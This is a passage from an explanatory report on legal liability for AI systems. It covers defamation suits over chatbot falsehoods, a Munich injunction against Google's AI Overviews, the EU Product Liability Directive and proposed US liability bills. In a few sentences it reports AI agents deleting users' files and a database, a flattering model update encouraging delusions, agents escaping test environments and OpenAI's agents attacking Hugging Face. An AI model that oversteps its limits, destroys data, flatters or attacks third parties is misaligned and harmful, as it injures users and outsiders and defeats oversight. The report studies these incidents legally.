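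The person or company that a false statement describes may not know it exists. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had backed out after reading, through Google, that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued Wolf River. The company would have had no way to know about potential customers who saw the same text and never called.

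In the United States the usual remedy is a claim for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. PPC Land counted at least six such suits over AI output in two years.

### What a claimant has to prove

A defamation claimant generally has to prove a false statement of fact about them, publication to someone else, fault and harm, though the details vary by state. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a local dentist lost her licence for fraud. Each element is harder to apply to the chatbot's reply than to a newspaper article.

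Courts ask whether a reasonable reader would take the words as a statement of fact. The reply about the dentist certainly looks like one, but the company will point to its warning that the chatbot can make mistakes, which newspapers don't print beside their articles.

Publication requires only one reader other than the dentist. A chatbot generates each reply for one user, unlike a newspaper article that every buyer gets, and the company holds the records of those replies. If the dentist types in her own name and gets the false reply, she has shown that the system can produce it, but not that anyone else has seen it.

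The fault she must prove depends on whether she is a private person or a public figure. A private person usually has to show negligence, judged by what a reasonable publisher would have done. A public figure, such as a politician or a prominent campaigner, has to show "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, it does not require spite. The Supreme Court created this rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to protect public debate. A public figure must also prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual preponderance. Both standards assume that a person wrote or approved the words. Nobody at the AI company did, so the dentist's lawyers would have to look for fault in how people designed, tested or corrected the system.

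Harm can include lost income and, in many states, humiliation or distress. Some states presume harm from especially damaging accusations, such as that someone committed a crime, under a doctrine called defamation per se. The presumption would help the dentist, whose would-be patients may have booked elsewhere without saying why.

Section 230, the online-services law that OpenAI invoked against the Raines, probably does not shield AI companies from these defamation claims. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh discusses why the law does not protect AI-generated content.

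### Walters v. OpenAI: a reader who knew better

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had filed against the attorney general of Washington state. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it could not open links. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT then generated a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with embezzlement or with Walters.

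The error was unlikely to mislead Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board and already had a copy of the complaint. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he established within an hour and a half that the summary was false. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia without ever asking it for a correction.

The Gwinnett County Superior Court let Walters's case against OpenAI go ahead in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2024), but he lost after both sides had produced their evidence. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three independent grounds (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

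Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, because Riehl had seen OpenAI's general warnings and ChatGPT had told him it could not read the document he was asking about. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reported that the claim also failed for lack of publication, because Riehl never passed the summary on. Loeb & Loeb do not list this ground, and one reader is normally enough to count as publication.

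Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would produce false statements. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because no amount of care could then protect the developer of a language model. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading, and nobody contradicted him. Air Canada had given Rivers no evidence of similar efforts, and he found the airline careless. Cason also classed Walters as a public figure, at least on gun rights, and found no actual malice.

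The simplest ground concerned harm. Walters conceded under oath that the summary had not harmed him, which defeated any presumption of harm. He also could not recover punitive damages under Georgia law because he had not requested a correction.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman thought the case was so weak that its lessons were limited. He also saw a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice, since a company that large more or less sets the practice. A claimant with real losses and their own expert could get a different result, even from the same judge.

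### Starbuck v. Google: a chatbot as a witness against its maker

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, had complained repeatedly before he sued. In December 2023 he posted on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist, and asked for a correction. A Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received further letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

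His lawsuit, filed that October, concerns 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools generated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of rape and stalking, and claims that he was convicted of assault and shot a man in the leg. Google has not argued that any of them is true. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* puts his claim at $15 million and quotes Google's reply that the issues mostly concerned Bard errors "that we addressed in 2023". That reply does not fit the 22 statements, which date from well after Google had folded Bard into Gemini.

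A Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026 (Adams, 2026). Google had argued that Starbuck failed to show publication, actual malice or harm.

His evidence of publication is thin. Two people he has not named asked him about accusations they had seen in Google's AI products. He also alleges that the AI generated an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of constant falsehood. The objection seems right as a matter of evidence, because a chatbot does not normally have access to records of other people's conversations, and the number may also be made up. But Adams had to accept the allegation unless it was impossible, and she would not call it impossible with so little information about what the system can do.

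She treated another supposed admission in the same way. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI disclosed a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but let it proceed to discovery. Delaware makes it unusually easy for claimants to get this far, because its courts require only that success be conceivable, whereas federal courts require that it be plausible. At trial Starbuck will have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, which will require Google's internal records or testimony from its staff.

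The law also requires Starbuck to show that the people responsible for the statements had the guilty state of mind. A plaintiff suing a newspaper can question the author and editor. Adams noted that there is hardly any case law on who the equivalent people are for an AI system, and she would not rule out Google's legal department. On harm, she accepted Starbuck's account of his fear of violence, including that someone was arrested over a threat to kill him.

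The case can now go to discovery. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot's false statement that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He settled that dispute within months and went on to advise Meta on AI bias. Someone less well known, such as a dentist, probably couldn't get an arrangement like this.

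### Wolf River Electric v. Google: a private company with lost contracts

Wolf River Electric's claim concerns AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of many Google search results. Its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), reproduces several of them. The one its staff found in September 2024 stated that the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. It cited four sources, but Wolf River alleges that none supports the statement. The attorney general did sue solar companies in 2022, but Wolf River is not among the ten parties listed in the official announcement. The AI had probably merged a search for one solar company with news about others.

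Google's autocomplete also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name, and anyone who accepted the suggestion got another false summary. Google explains that such suggestions reflect real searches, so worried customers who searched for the lawsuit may have led more people to the false claim.

Google may be able to defend parts of the summaries. Two of the cited sources never mention Wolf River, but another was a customer's review of the company. Some of the milder complaints could have a basis, but that would not excuse the invented government lawsuit.

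Wolf River can identify specific losses, which Walters and Starbuck could not. On 5 March 2025 a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google had displayed, even though Wolf River's chief executive assured the customer that it was false. The company claims $24.7 million in losses for 2024 and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. These totals will need much better proof than the single contract. About 165 cancelled contracts of that size would add up to $24.7 million, and a business normally recovers its lost profit on a contract, not the full price.

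The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River has evidence of financial loss and appears not to be a public figure. If it is not a public figure, it needs to prove only negligence. Wolf River alleges that the false text was still online when the company sued, six months after its staff found the text. The important date for deciding fault, though, is when Google learned of the error.

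No judge has ruled on whether Google defamed Wolf River. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline, which started when Google received Wolf River's letter demanding $24.7 million. A federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court on 9 January 2026.

### When a warning protects the company

A disclaimer protects a company less in a defamation case than in a contract dispute. A customer who accepts a company's terms may give up some rights, but Wolf River never agreed to let Google publish errors about it. The disclaimer therefore matters only as evidence of how readers would understand the statement and how much care the company took.

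Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but…", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). The comparison has a sound legal basis, since American courts have long held people liable for repeating a rumour even if they call it a rumour. But it fits Riehl's conversation badly, because ChatGPT had told him that it could not read the document it went on to summarise. That warning is much more informative than a general notice that AI makes mistakes.

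Goldman observes that there would be no point in bringing these cases if general disclaimers were enough. Disclaimers should count for least where the product's design encourages trust. A search summary with four links beside it looks as if somebody has checked it, and Wolf River's customer left even after the chief executive specifically denied the claim. Adams declined to consider Google's disclaimers because she had no evidence of what they said or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. She added that under Delaware law a claimant need not prove that readers believed the statement. Riehl's disbelief would therefore have helped OpenAI less in Delaware than in Georgia.

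### When continuing after a complaint counts against it

A company that has just learned of a false statement can say it did not know, but that answer becomes weaker each time the statement reappears after a complaint. Ignoring a specific, well-supported complaint is good evidence of negligence. It can also help a public figure prove actual malice, although a complaint that only denies the statement is rarely enough, since people deny true accusations too. An AI company can often find out quickly whether the statement is false by opening the sources its own system cited.

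According to Adams, Starbuck might prove that his letters identified the false statements and reached the people responsible for the AI's output. He might also prove that those people could have corrected it but did nothing while other users kept receiving the same claims. All of this is still uncertain, including the contents of the letters, which neither side gave to the court.

Language models also complicate notice. A newspaper can take down a false article, but a model generates each answer anew and may invent a different accusation the next day. Google knew in 2023 that Bard had linked Starbuck to a white supremacist, but that does not mean it knew Gemini would invent a shooting. His best examples of false statements made after notice are probably the four in August 2025 that he took part in the Capitol attack, if his letters had mentioned that claim. Google could have stopped its AI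 tools from answering any question about him, but doing this for everyone who complains would also remove a lot of accurate information.

James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, may have better evidence of repetition. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that Google falsely described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence. He sued, and alleges that the same claim appeared in an AI Overview in June 2026, when Google had been defending the lawsuit for at least nine months. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026.

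### The Munich injunction

Two German publishers got an order against Google much faster. When users searched for Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond with the word "scam", which autocomplete suggested, an AI Overview described the company as known for dubious business practices. The overview had confused the publishers with other companies, according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*. The publishers sent Google a formal warning early in 2026. A later search, on 10 February, still produced a similar answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation, a first*.

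On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. The judges treated the overview as Google's own statement because it combined material from several websites into an answer that none of them contained. Google therefore lost the protection that search engines usually have when they only link to other people's pages. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor, a reporter for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, wrote that the judges rejected this because nothing in the overview indicated that it was unreliable. The Hamm judges had dismissed a similar argument from Aesthetify.

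German law does not require proof of fault or financial loss for an order to stop a false statement, so the publishers could succeed without showing what anyone at Google knew or how many customers they had lost. American judges are much more reluctant to forbid speech, particularly before a final judgment, so Wolf River could not count on such an order early in its case. The Munich ruling is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal. The ruling also awards the publishers no compensation, for which they would normally need to prove both fault and loss.

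## The EU Product Liability Directive and the proposed US liability laws

Most claimants so far, including the publishers in Munich, have relied on laws that predate generative AI. Legislators are now writing rules with AI in mind. By 9 December 2026, all 27 EU states must have laws that make the manufacturer of defective software, including AI, liable without proof of carelessness. American senators have proposed similar rules, but Congress has not enacted them. The European rules will mainly help people injured by AI products and will do very little for people who only lose money, as Moffatt and the Claude subscribers did.

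### Software as a product

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) replaces a directive from 1985. An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and member states generally may not make those laws stricter or more lenient than this directive. It defines products to include software, so European judges will not have to consider, as Conway did in Florida, whether an app is a product. This applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or the company's servers, and whether or not the customer pays for it.

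The directive exempts free and open-source software if nobody supplies it commercially. A student who publishes a model for anyone to use is therefore not liable, but a company that builds the model into a paid app is. Supplying software in exchange for personal data also counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve security or compatibility.

The recitals, explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the binding articles, add that information is not a product. Chatbot developers will probably rely on this. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was unrelated to the paper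 as a physical object.

If a chatbot gave the same advice, the developer would cite that ruling. The injured user would answer that a newspaper only prints what a columnist wrote, whereas a chatbot composes the advice itself, so bad advice is a fault in how the software works. The user seems to have the better argument, since according to the recitals software can cause damage "through its execution". No court has yet decided this question under the new directive.

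### Who can be liable

The manufacturer is liable, and so is a company that puts its own name on a product someone else made. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that companies that sell AI agents under their own brand will therefore be liable for harm to people even if they are not at fault, but not for money the agent loses.

The maker of a defective component can be liable too. Suppose a toy company builds a talking bear on another company's language model, and the bear encourages a child to swallow a battery. The parents can claim against both companies on the child's behalf and recover the full damages from either one. The model's developer can avoid liability if it proves that the danger came from the bear's design or from the toy company's instructions.

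Many AI developers are outside the EU, in which case a claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Large American developers tend to supply Europeans through a subsidiary in Ireland, which might count as the importer. If there is no importer or representative, the claimant can sue the company that stores and dispatches the product, but this is little help with software that isn't kept in a warehouse. A shop or other distributor is liable only if it fails to identify its supplier or a responsible company in the EU within a month of the claimant's request.

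### When software is defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A chatbot that is merely unhelpful is not defective, because the test concerns safety. Judges must decide what safety the public at large is entitled to expect, considering how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it and what its intended users need.

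One recital of the EU directive weakens two arguments that AI companies have made in American courts. Under the recital, a company cannot make a dangerous product safe simply by listing everything that might go wrong, so a notice that a chatbot makes mistakes would not be enough. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, particularly by children, so OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms of use would be weaker in Europe.

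Judges must also consider a product's ability to learn after it goes on sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes, so the fact that it never programmed the behaviour is not a defence by itself.

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. That makes sense for a kettle, which the maker cannot alter after selling it. But an AI company can usually change its product at any time. While it keeps that control, it remains liable for defects that its updates introduce and for failing to provide updates needed to keep the product safe. If a June update made a companion app encourage users' delusions, the company could not escape liability by showing that the app was safe in January.

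The European Parliament and Council of the EU also tried not to discourage repairs, so under the directive, releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. The fact that OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o would not have been enough to prove a defect in the flattering update, although a judge could have considered it along with other evidence.

### Which losses count

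Only people can claim under the directive, not companies, and only for three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the claimant does not use professionally

If one of these occurs, the claimant can recover the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills, funeral costs and lost income. But a purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy does not give rise to a claim.

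The translator whose AI assistant deleted nine chapters would get nothing under these rules because she used the files for work. The recitals give deleted files as an example of damage worth compensating, but a file used even partly for work would not count. A laptop used for both work and family would. According to the recitals, the stricter rule for data is meant to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits. The rule also excludes most of the well-known deletions by AI agents, including those of Lemkin's database and Baude's lecture notes.

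If the assistant had deleted her family photographs instead, she could claim the cost of recovering them. She would have no financial loss if she could restore them free from a backup. National law would determine whether she could claim for the distress of losing them permanently. Small claims will become easier to bring because the new rules drop a €500 deductible on property damage, as Januschewsky (2026) notes for Austria in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

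Four failures like those in the earlier cases show how much the choice of losses matters.

| Failure | Claim under the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a fare rule | No | The passenger loses only money |
| A coding tool gets worse | Usually not | The tool is less useful but not unsafe; a hobbyist whose files it corrupts might have a claim |
| A phone lacks an advertised AI feature | No | The buyer overpaid for a phone that is safe to use |
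| A teenager dies after months with a chatbot | Possibly | Death counts, but the family must establish a defect and causation |

The directive leaves other rights intact, so the first three customers could still use contract or consumer law, including the EU's separate rules on digital services.

### Getting evidence and using presumptions

A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. This is difficult against an AI company because the company holds nearly all the technical evidence. The directive gives claimants access to some of that evidence and lets courts presume some of these points.

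Parents whose son died by suicide after using a companion app might sue the company that made it. If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, perhaps the chat logs on his phone, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. The judge can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form instead of handing over millions of lines of logs. The company can also request relevant evidence from the parents, which might involve painful questions about their son's medical history.

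A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence it was supposed to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- The damage results from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The second could matter a great deal for AI. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* warns companies that breaking the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, could lead courts to presume that their product is defective. But the rule they broke must be meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred. A company's failure to install a safeguard required for children might therefore help the parents, but a missed filing deadline would not.

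Once the parents have established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that kind of defect. This presumption would work better for a fire started by an overheating smart oven than for a suicide, which usually has several causes and may have nothing to do with an app.

The parents would therefore probably need a further presumption, which applies when the defect or causation is excessively difficult to prove, particularly because of technical complexity. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or causation is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology and add that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that she faces such difficulties.

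How much the presumption helps depends on the country. German judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact. If a German judge thought it 60% likely that the app's design had caused the death, the parents would ordinarily lose. With the presumption, they would win unless the company rebutted it. In Ireland, civil claimants need only show that something is more likely than not, so 60% would be enough without the presumption.

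Companies can rebut all these presumptions. In this case, the company might show that the boy had planned his suicide before he installed the app.

### Defences, time limits and contract terms

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, whether or not the company's staff knew it. A chatbot developer would struggle to use this defence for flattery or invented facts, since researchers have studied both for years. The defence might succeed if a model developed an entirely new kind of dangerous behaviour.

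A manufacturer is also not liable if it never put the product on the market or into service, or if the defect results from a design the law required. A court can reduce the award if the injured person was also at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the harm. If a hacker exploits a security flaw in a home robot and injures its owner, the owner can claim full damages from the manufacturer, even though the hacker is also to blame.

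A claimant has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The final deadline is ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, but an ordinary update does not.

Companies cannot exclude or limit this liability in their terms, and member states cannot cap it. The liability cap in Anthropic's terms, which is at least $100, would not limit a claim by someone Claude had injured. The rule does not affect how the terms apply to disputes over poor service and lost money, which is where most customers encounter them.

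### Which products, from what date, in which countries

The new rules apply to products that companies first put on the EU market, or into service, after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May. The 1985 directive covers products marketed before 9 December, so under the original text neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day.

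The more important uncertainty is how the date applies to chatbots already on sale. ChatGPT has been available since 2022, but the model behind it has changed many times. A user injured in 2027 could argue that a new model is a new product, or at least a substantial modification of the old one. Unless other safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it creates or increases a hazard and alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the company's first risk assessment did not foresee. OpenAI might reply that the change was foreseen because it had always planned to improve the model.

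EU member states are at different stages of passing the laws the directive requires. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky wrote on 4 December that Austria's government had consulted on a draft until 12 November but had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

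Delay can hurt claimants because nobody can rely directly on an EU directive against a private company. If Austria is late, an Austrian injured by a new app would have to sue under the existing law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they cannot rewrite it. The injured person might be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state for its delay, but that would require another lawsuit.

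National laws will also differ somewhat. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the development risk defence, which the directive allows, while Germany keeps the defence for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to show excessive difficulty. The directive does not expressly permit such wording, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether it is lawful.

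### The AI Liability Directive that the EU dropped

In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have applied to claims based on fault, such as negligence, and covered companies that use AI as well as those that make it. Wiggin's *EU AI Liability Directive* quotes the Commission's reasoning that a victim must normally prove who did something wrong, and that the complexity and opacity of AI can make this very hard.

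The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and it would have created a presumption about causation. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications without the legally required human checks, and wrongly rejects a shop owner's application. She would have had to prove that the bank broke a duty meant to protect people like her, that this probably influenced the system's output, and that the output caused her loss. The court would then have presumed that the missing checks led to the output, a link hidden inside the software.

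The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it did not expect member states to agree on it. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) noted that US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. American pressure may have contributed, but the proposal was already in trouble. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. That December, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

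The dispute resumed in October 2026, after AI agents escaped from test environments. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela said national governments had been very reluctant to proceed, and that the AI Act and the new product rules already cover some aspects of liability. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centre-right member Arba Kokalari considers the AI Act a full rulebook and wants less regulation.

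A few days before Kokalari spoke, Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued in an interview that fines under the Act can punish companies without compensating victims. He is right, and this is a serious weakness in Kokalari's argument. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. But the product liability rules cover exploding chargers, and from 9 December they will treat an AI product that starts a fire in the same way.

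The product directive does not cover other losses. The shop owner has lost only money, a company whose data an agent destroys is not a natural person, and a job applicant may have suffered discrimination. Their fault-based claims depend on national law (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Van Sparrentak also wants new rules to cover testing and development. The directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents attacked it, because Hugging Face is a company and the models were experimental.

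The withdrawn proposal would have closed only part of this gap, because it made causation easier to prove but created no new right to compensation. In Germany, for example, the general law of negligence usually does not cover purely financial loss, so the shop owner might have lost her case even with the presumption. Supporters of the withdrawal wanted simpler rules for business, but a company that sells an AI system across the EU still faces 27 sets of national rules on fault.

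### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* is the American bill closest to the EU's product liability rules. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, the same month Garcia testified before senators. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide.

Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue within four years under the proposed AI LEAD Act, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise, and strictly liable for a defective product that was unreasonably dangerous. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. An airline that merely put a faulty chatbot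 on its website would therefore not normally be liable under the bill. An affected passenger could probably still sue under state law, which the bill would override only where the two conflict.

The bill's definition of harm is wider than the EU's and includes financial and reputational injury, so the translator could at least try to recover her $6,000 fee. The bill would also restrict the developer's use of unfair terms to avoid paying. She would still have to prove a design fault, a missing warning or a broken promise.

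Supporters argue that AI companies will design safer products if victims can sue. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition points out that product liability already covers everything from car brakes to aspirin. The bill would most clearly help families by sparing them the argument over whether an app is a product, which Garcia had to win before she could get any evidence. The bill could not remove the free-speech defence, because Congress cannot override the First Amendment.

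Critics can point out that the bill defines an AI system broadly enough to include an email program's spam filter, and that it would apply to harm that occurred before it became law. Barnes & Thornburg think this retroactivity raises concerns about fairness. The objection is strongest against strict liability, because a developer in 2023 could not have known that Congress would later make it pay for defects it had taken care to avoid. It is weaker for careless design, which was already a ground for lawsuits in every state.

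### Liability for rogue agents

In autumn 2026, senators from both parties pushed to make the makers and users of advanced AI models civilly and criminally liable for the systems' misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They hope this will give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman has floated a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

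The case for such a law is strong when an AI agent attacks a third party. Hugging Face had not accepted OpenAI's terms for the test and had no say in the precautions. Only OpenAI could have made the test environment more secure.

Misuse by a customer is harder to address. A developer may be unable to tell a criminal's request from that of a security researcher testing her own system, and a rule that punished every mistake would push the developer to refuse both. Criminal liability also traditionally requires a guilty state of mind. A law that imprisoned managers for a customer's actions, without proof that the managers knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it, would depart from that principle. A bill's general aim will matter less than its wording on these points and on who could bring a civil claim.

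### A proposal to limit developers' liability

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, proposed the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would limit developers' liability for AI tools used by doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals. A client harmed by a tool's error could still sue the professional but generally not the developer. To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to publish how the model works and how it is meant to behave, and tell professionals about its known weaknesses. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or intentionally.

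Suppose a radiologist relies on an AI tool that misses tumours unusually often in patients under 40, and the developer has disclosed this. Lummis's best argument is that the radiologist knows the patient, is trained to check the result and can order another scan, while the developer can do none of these things. Without the bill, the developer might also keep quiet about weaknesses that lawyers could use against it.

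However, a busy radiologist cannot inspect the model, and the developer may be the only one able to fix it. A developer that carelessly left younger patients out of the training data would pay nothing as long as it disclosed the result. An injured patient would depend entirely on the radiologist's insurance, and would get nothing if the radiologist had acted reasonably. An EU state could not pass such a law for injuries covered by the Product Liability Directive.

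The shield would not have affected the claims of Garcia or the Raines, because no professional stood between their sons and the chatbots.

| Proposal | Who could sue | For what | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, state attorneys general, the US Attorney General | Harm from AI systems, including financial loss | Negligence, broken promise or strict liability, depending on the claim | In committee |
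| Senators' push, autumn 2026 | Prosecutors for crimes; civil claimants would depend on the wording | Misuse of advanced AI, such as cyberattacks | Would depend on the wording | Proposal |
| RISE Act | No new claimants; clients could still sue the professional | Errors in AI tools used by professionals | Developer immune if it makes the required disclosures and is not reckless | Introduced June 2025 |

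The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. Durbin is retiring from the Senate at the same time, so Hawley would need another Democrat to reintroduce the AI LEAD Act with him.

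## Whether market pressure can replace liability

Supporters of the new European rules and the AI LEAD Act assume that AI companies will not take enough care unless injured people can sue them. Some economists doubt this, because a company that sells dangerous products can lose customers even if nobody sues, and lawsuits are expensive. Polinsky and Shavell made the best-known version of this argument in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They had cars, drugs and aircraft in mind, and concluded that for many widely sold products the costs of product liability probably outweigh its benefits.

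### The case for relying on customers and regulators

Polinsky and Shavell credit liability only with the safety it adds beyond what customers and regulators already bring about. If a $25 chainsaw guard prevents $100 of injuries on average, buyers who understand this will pay $25 more for it, and the manufacturer will fit the guard even without the threat of a lawsuit.

Customers can react strongly when a product is linked to harm, but the company they punish may have done nothing wrong. Odwalla, a juice company, lost 90% of its sales in 1996 when its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. The painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from capsules that a criminal had contaminated. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, though a government study blamed the drivers.

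Polinsky and Shavell accept that market pressure is weak when a harm is small, rare, slow to appear, hard to trace or concealed. They expect this weakness to matter less for widely sold products, because journalists and regulators watch those closely. A faulty heater from a small local manufacturer might never make the news, so they think liability is more useful for products like that.

The argument that market pressure can replace liability also depends on regulation. In 2010 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had a budget of over $856 million, and about 3,000 people worked in the federal Center for Drug Evaluation and Research. A new drug has to go through clinical trials before anyone can sell it. No American agency approves chatbots in this way, so the argument is weaker for AI even if customers are just as alert.

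### Whether more lawsuits made products safer

American product liability expanded greatly in the 1970s and 1980s. If it made products much safer, accident rates should have fallen faster as lawsuits multiplied. Polinsky and Shavell found studies that tested for this effect in three products.

| Product | Growth in liability | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | The industry's costs for claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rates kept falling, but more slowly than before |
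| Cars | Lawsuits over how well cars protect people in a crash increased between 1950 and 1988 | No detectable effect on deaths |
| A vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | Lawsuits rose from 2 a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987 | The vaccine stayed essentially the same |

Liability raised prices. The vaccine became twenty times as expensive, and over a million fewer preschool children received it. Sales of new small aircraft fell from 17,811 in 1978 to 1,143 a decade later, and manufacturers blamed price increases caused by liability.

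John Graham, who did the research on cars, also studied five safety problems in detail, including the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tank. He found that manufacturers responded mainly to their reputations and to regulators. Liability sometimes sped up an improvement, but he did not consider liability necessary in any of the five cases.

### What it costs to compensate people through the courts

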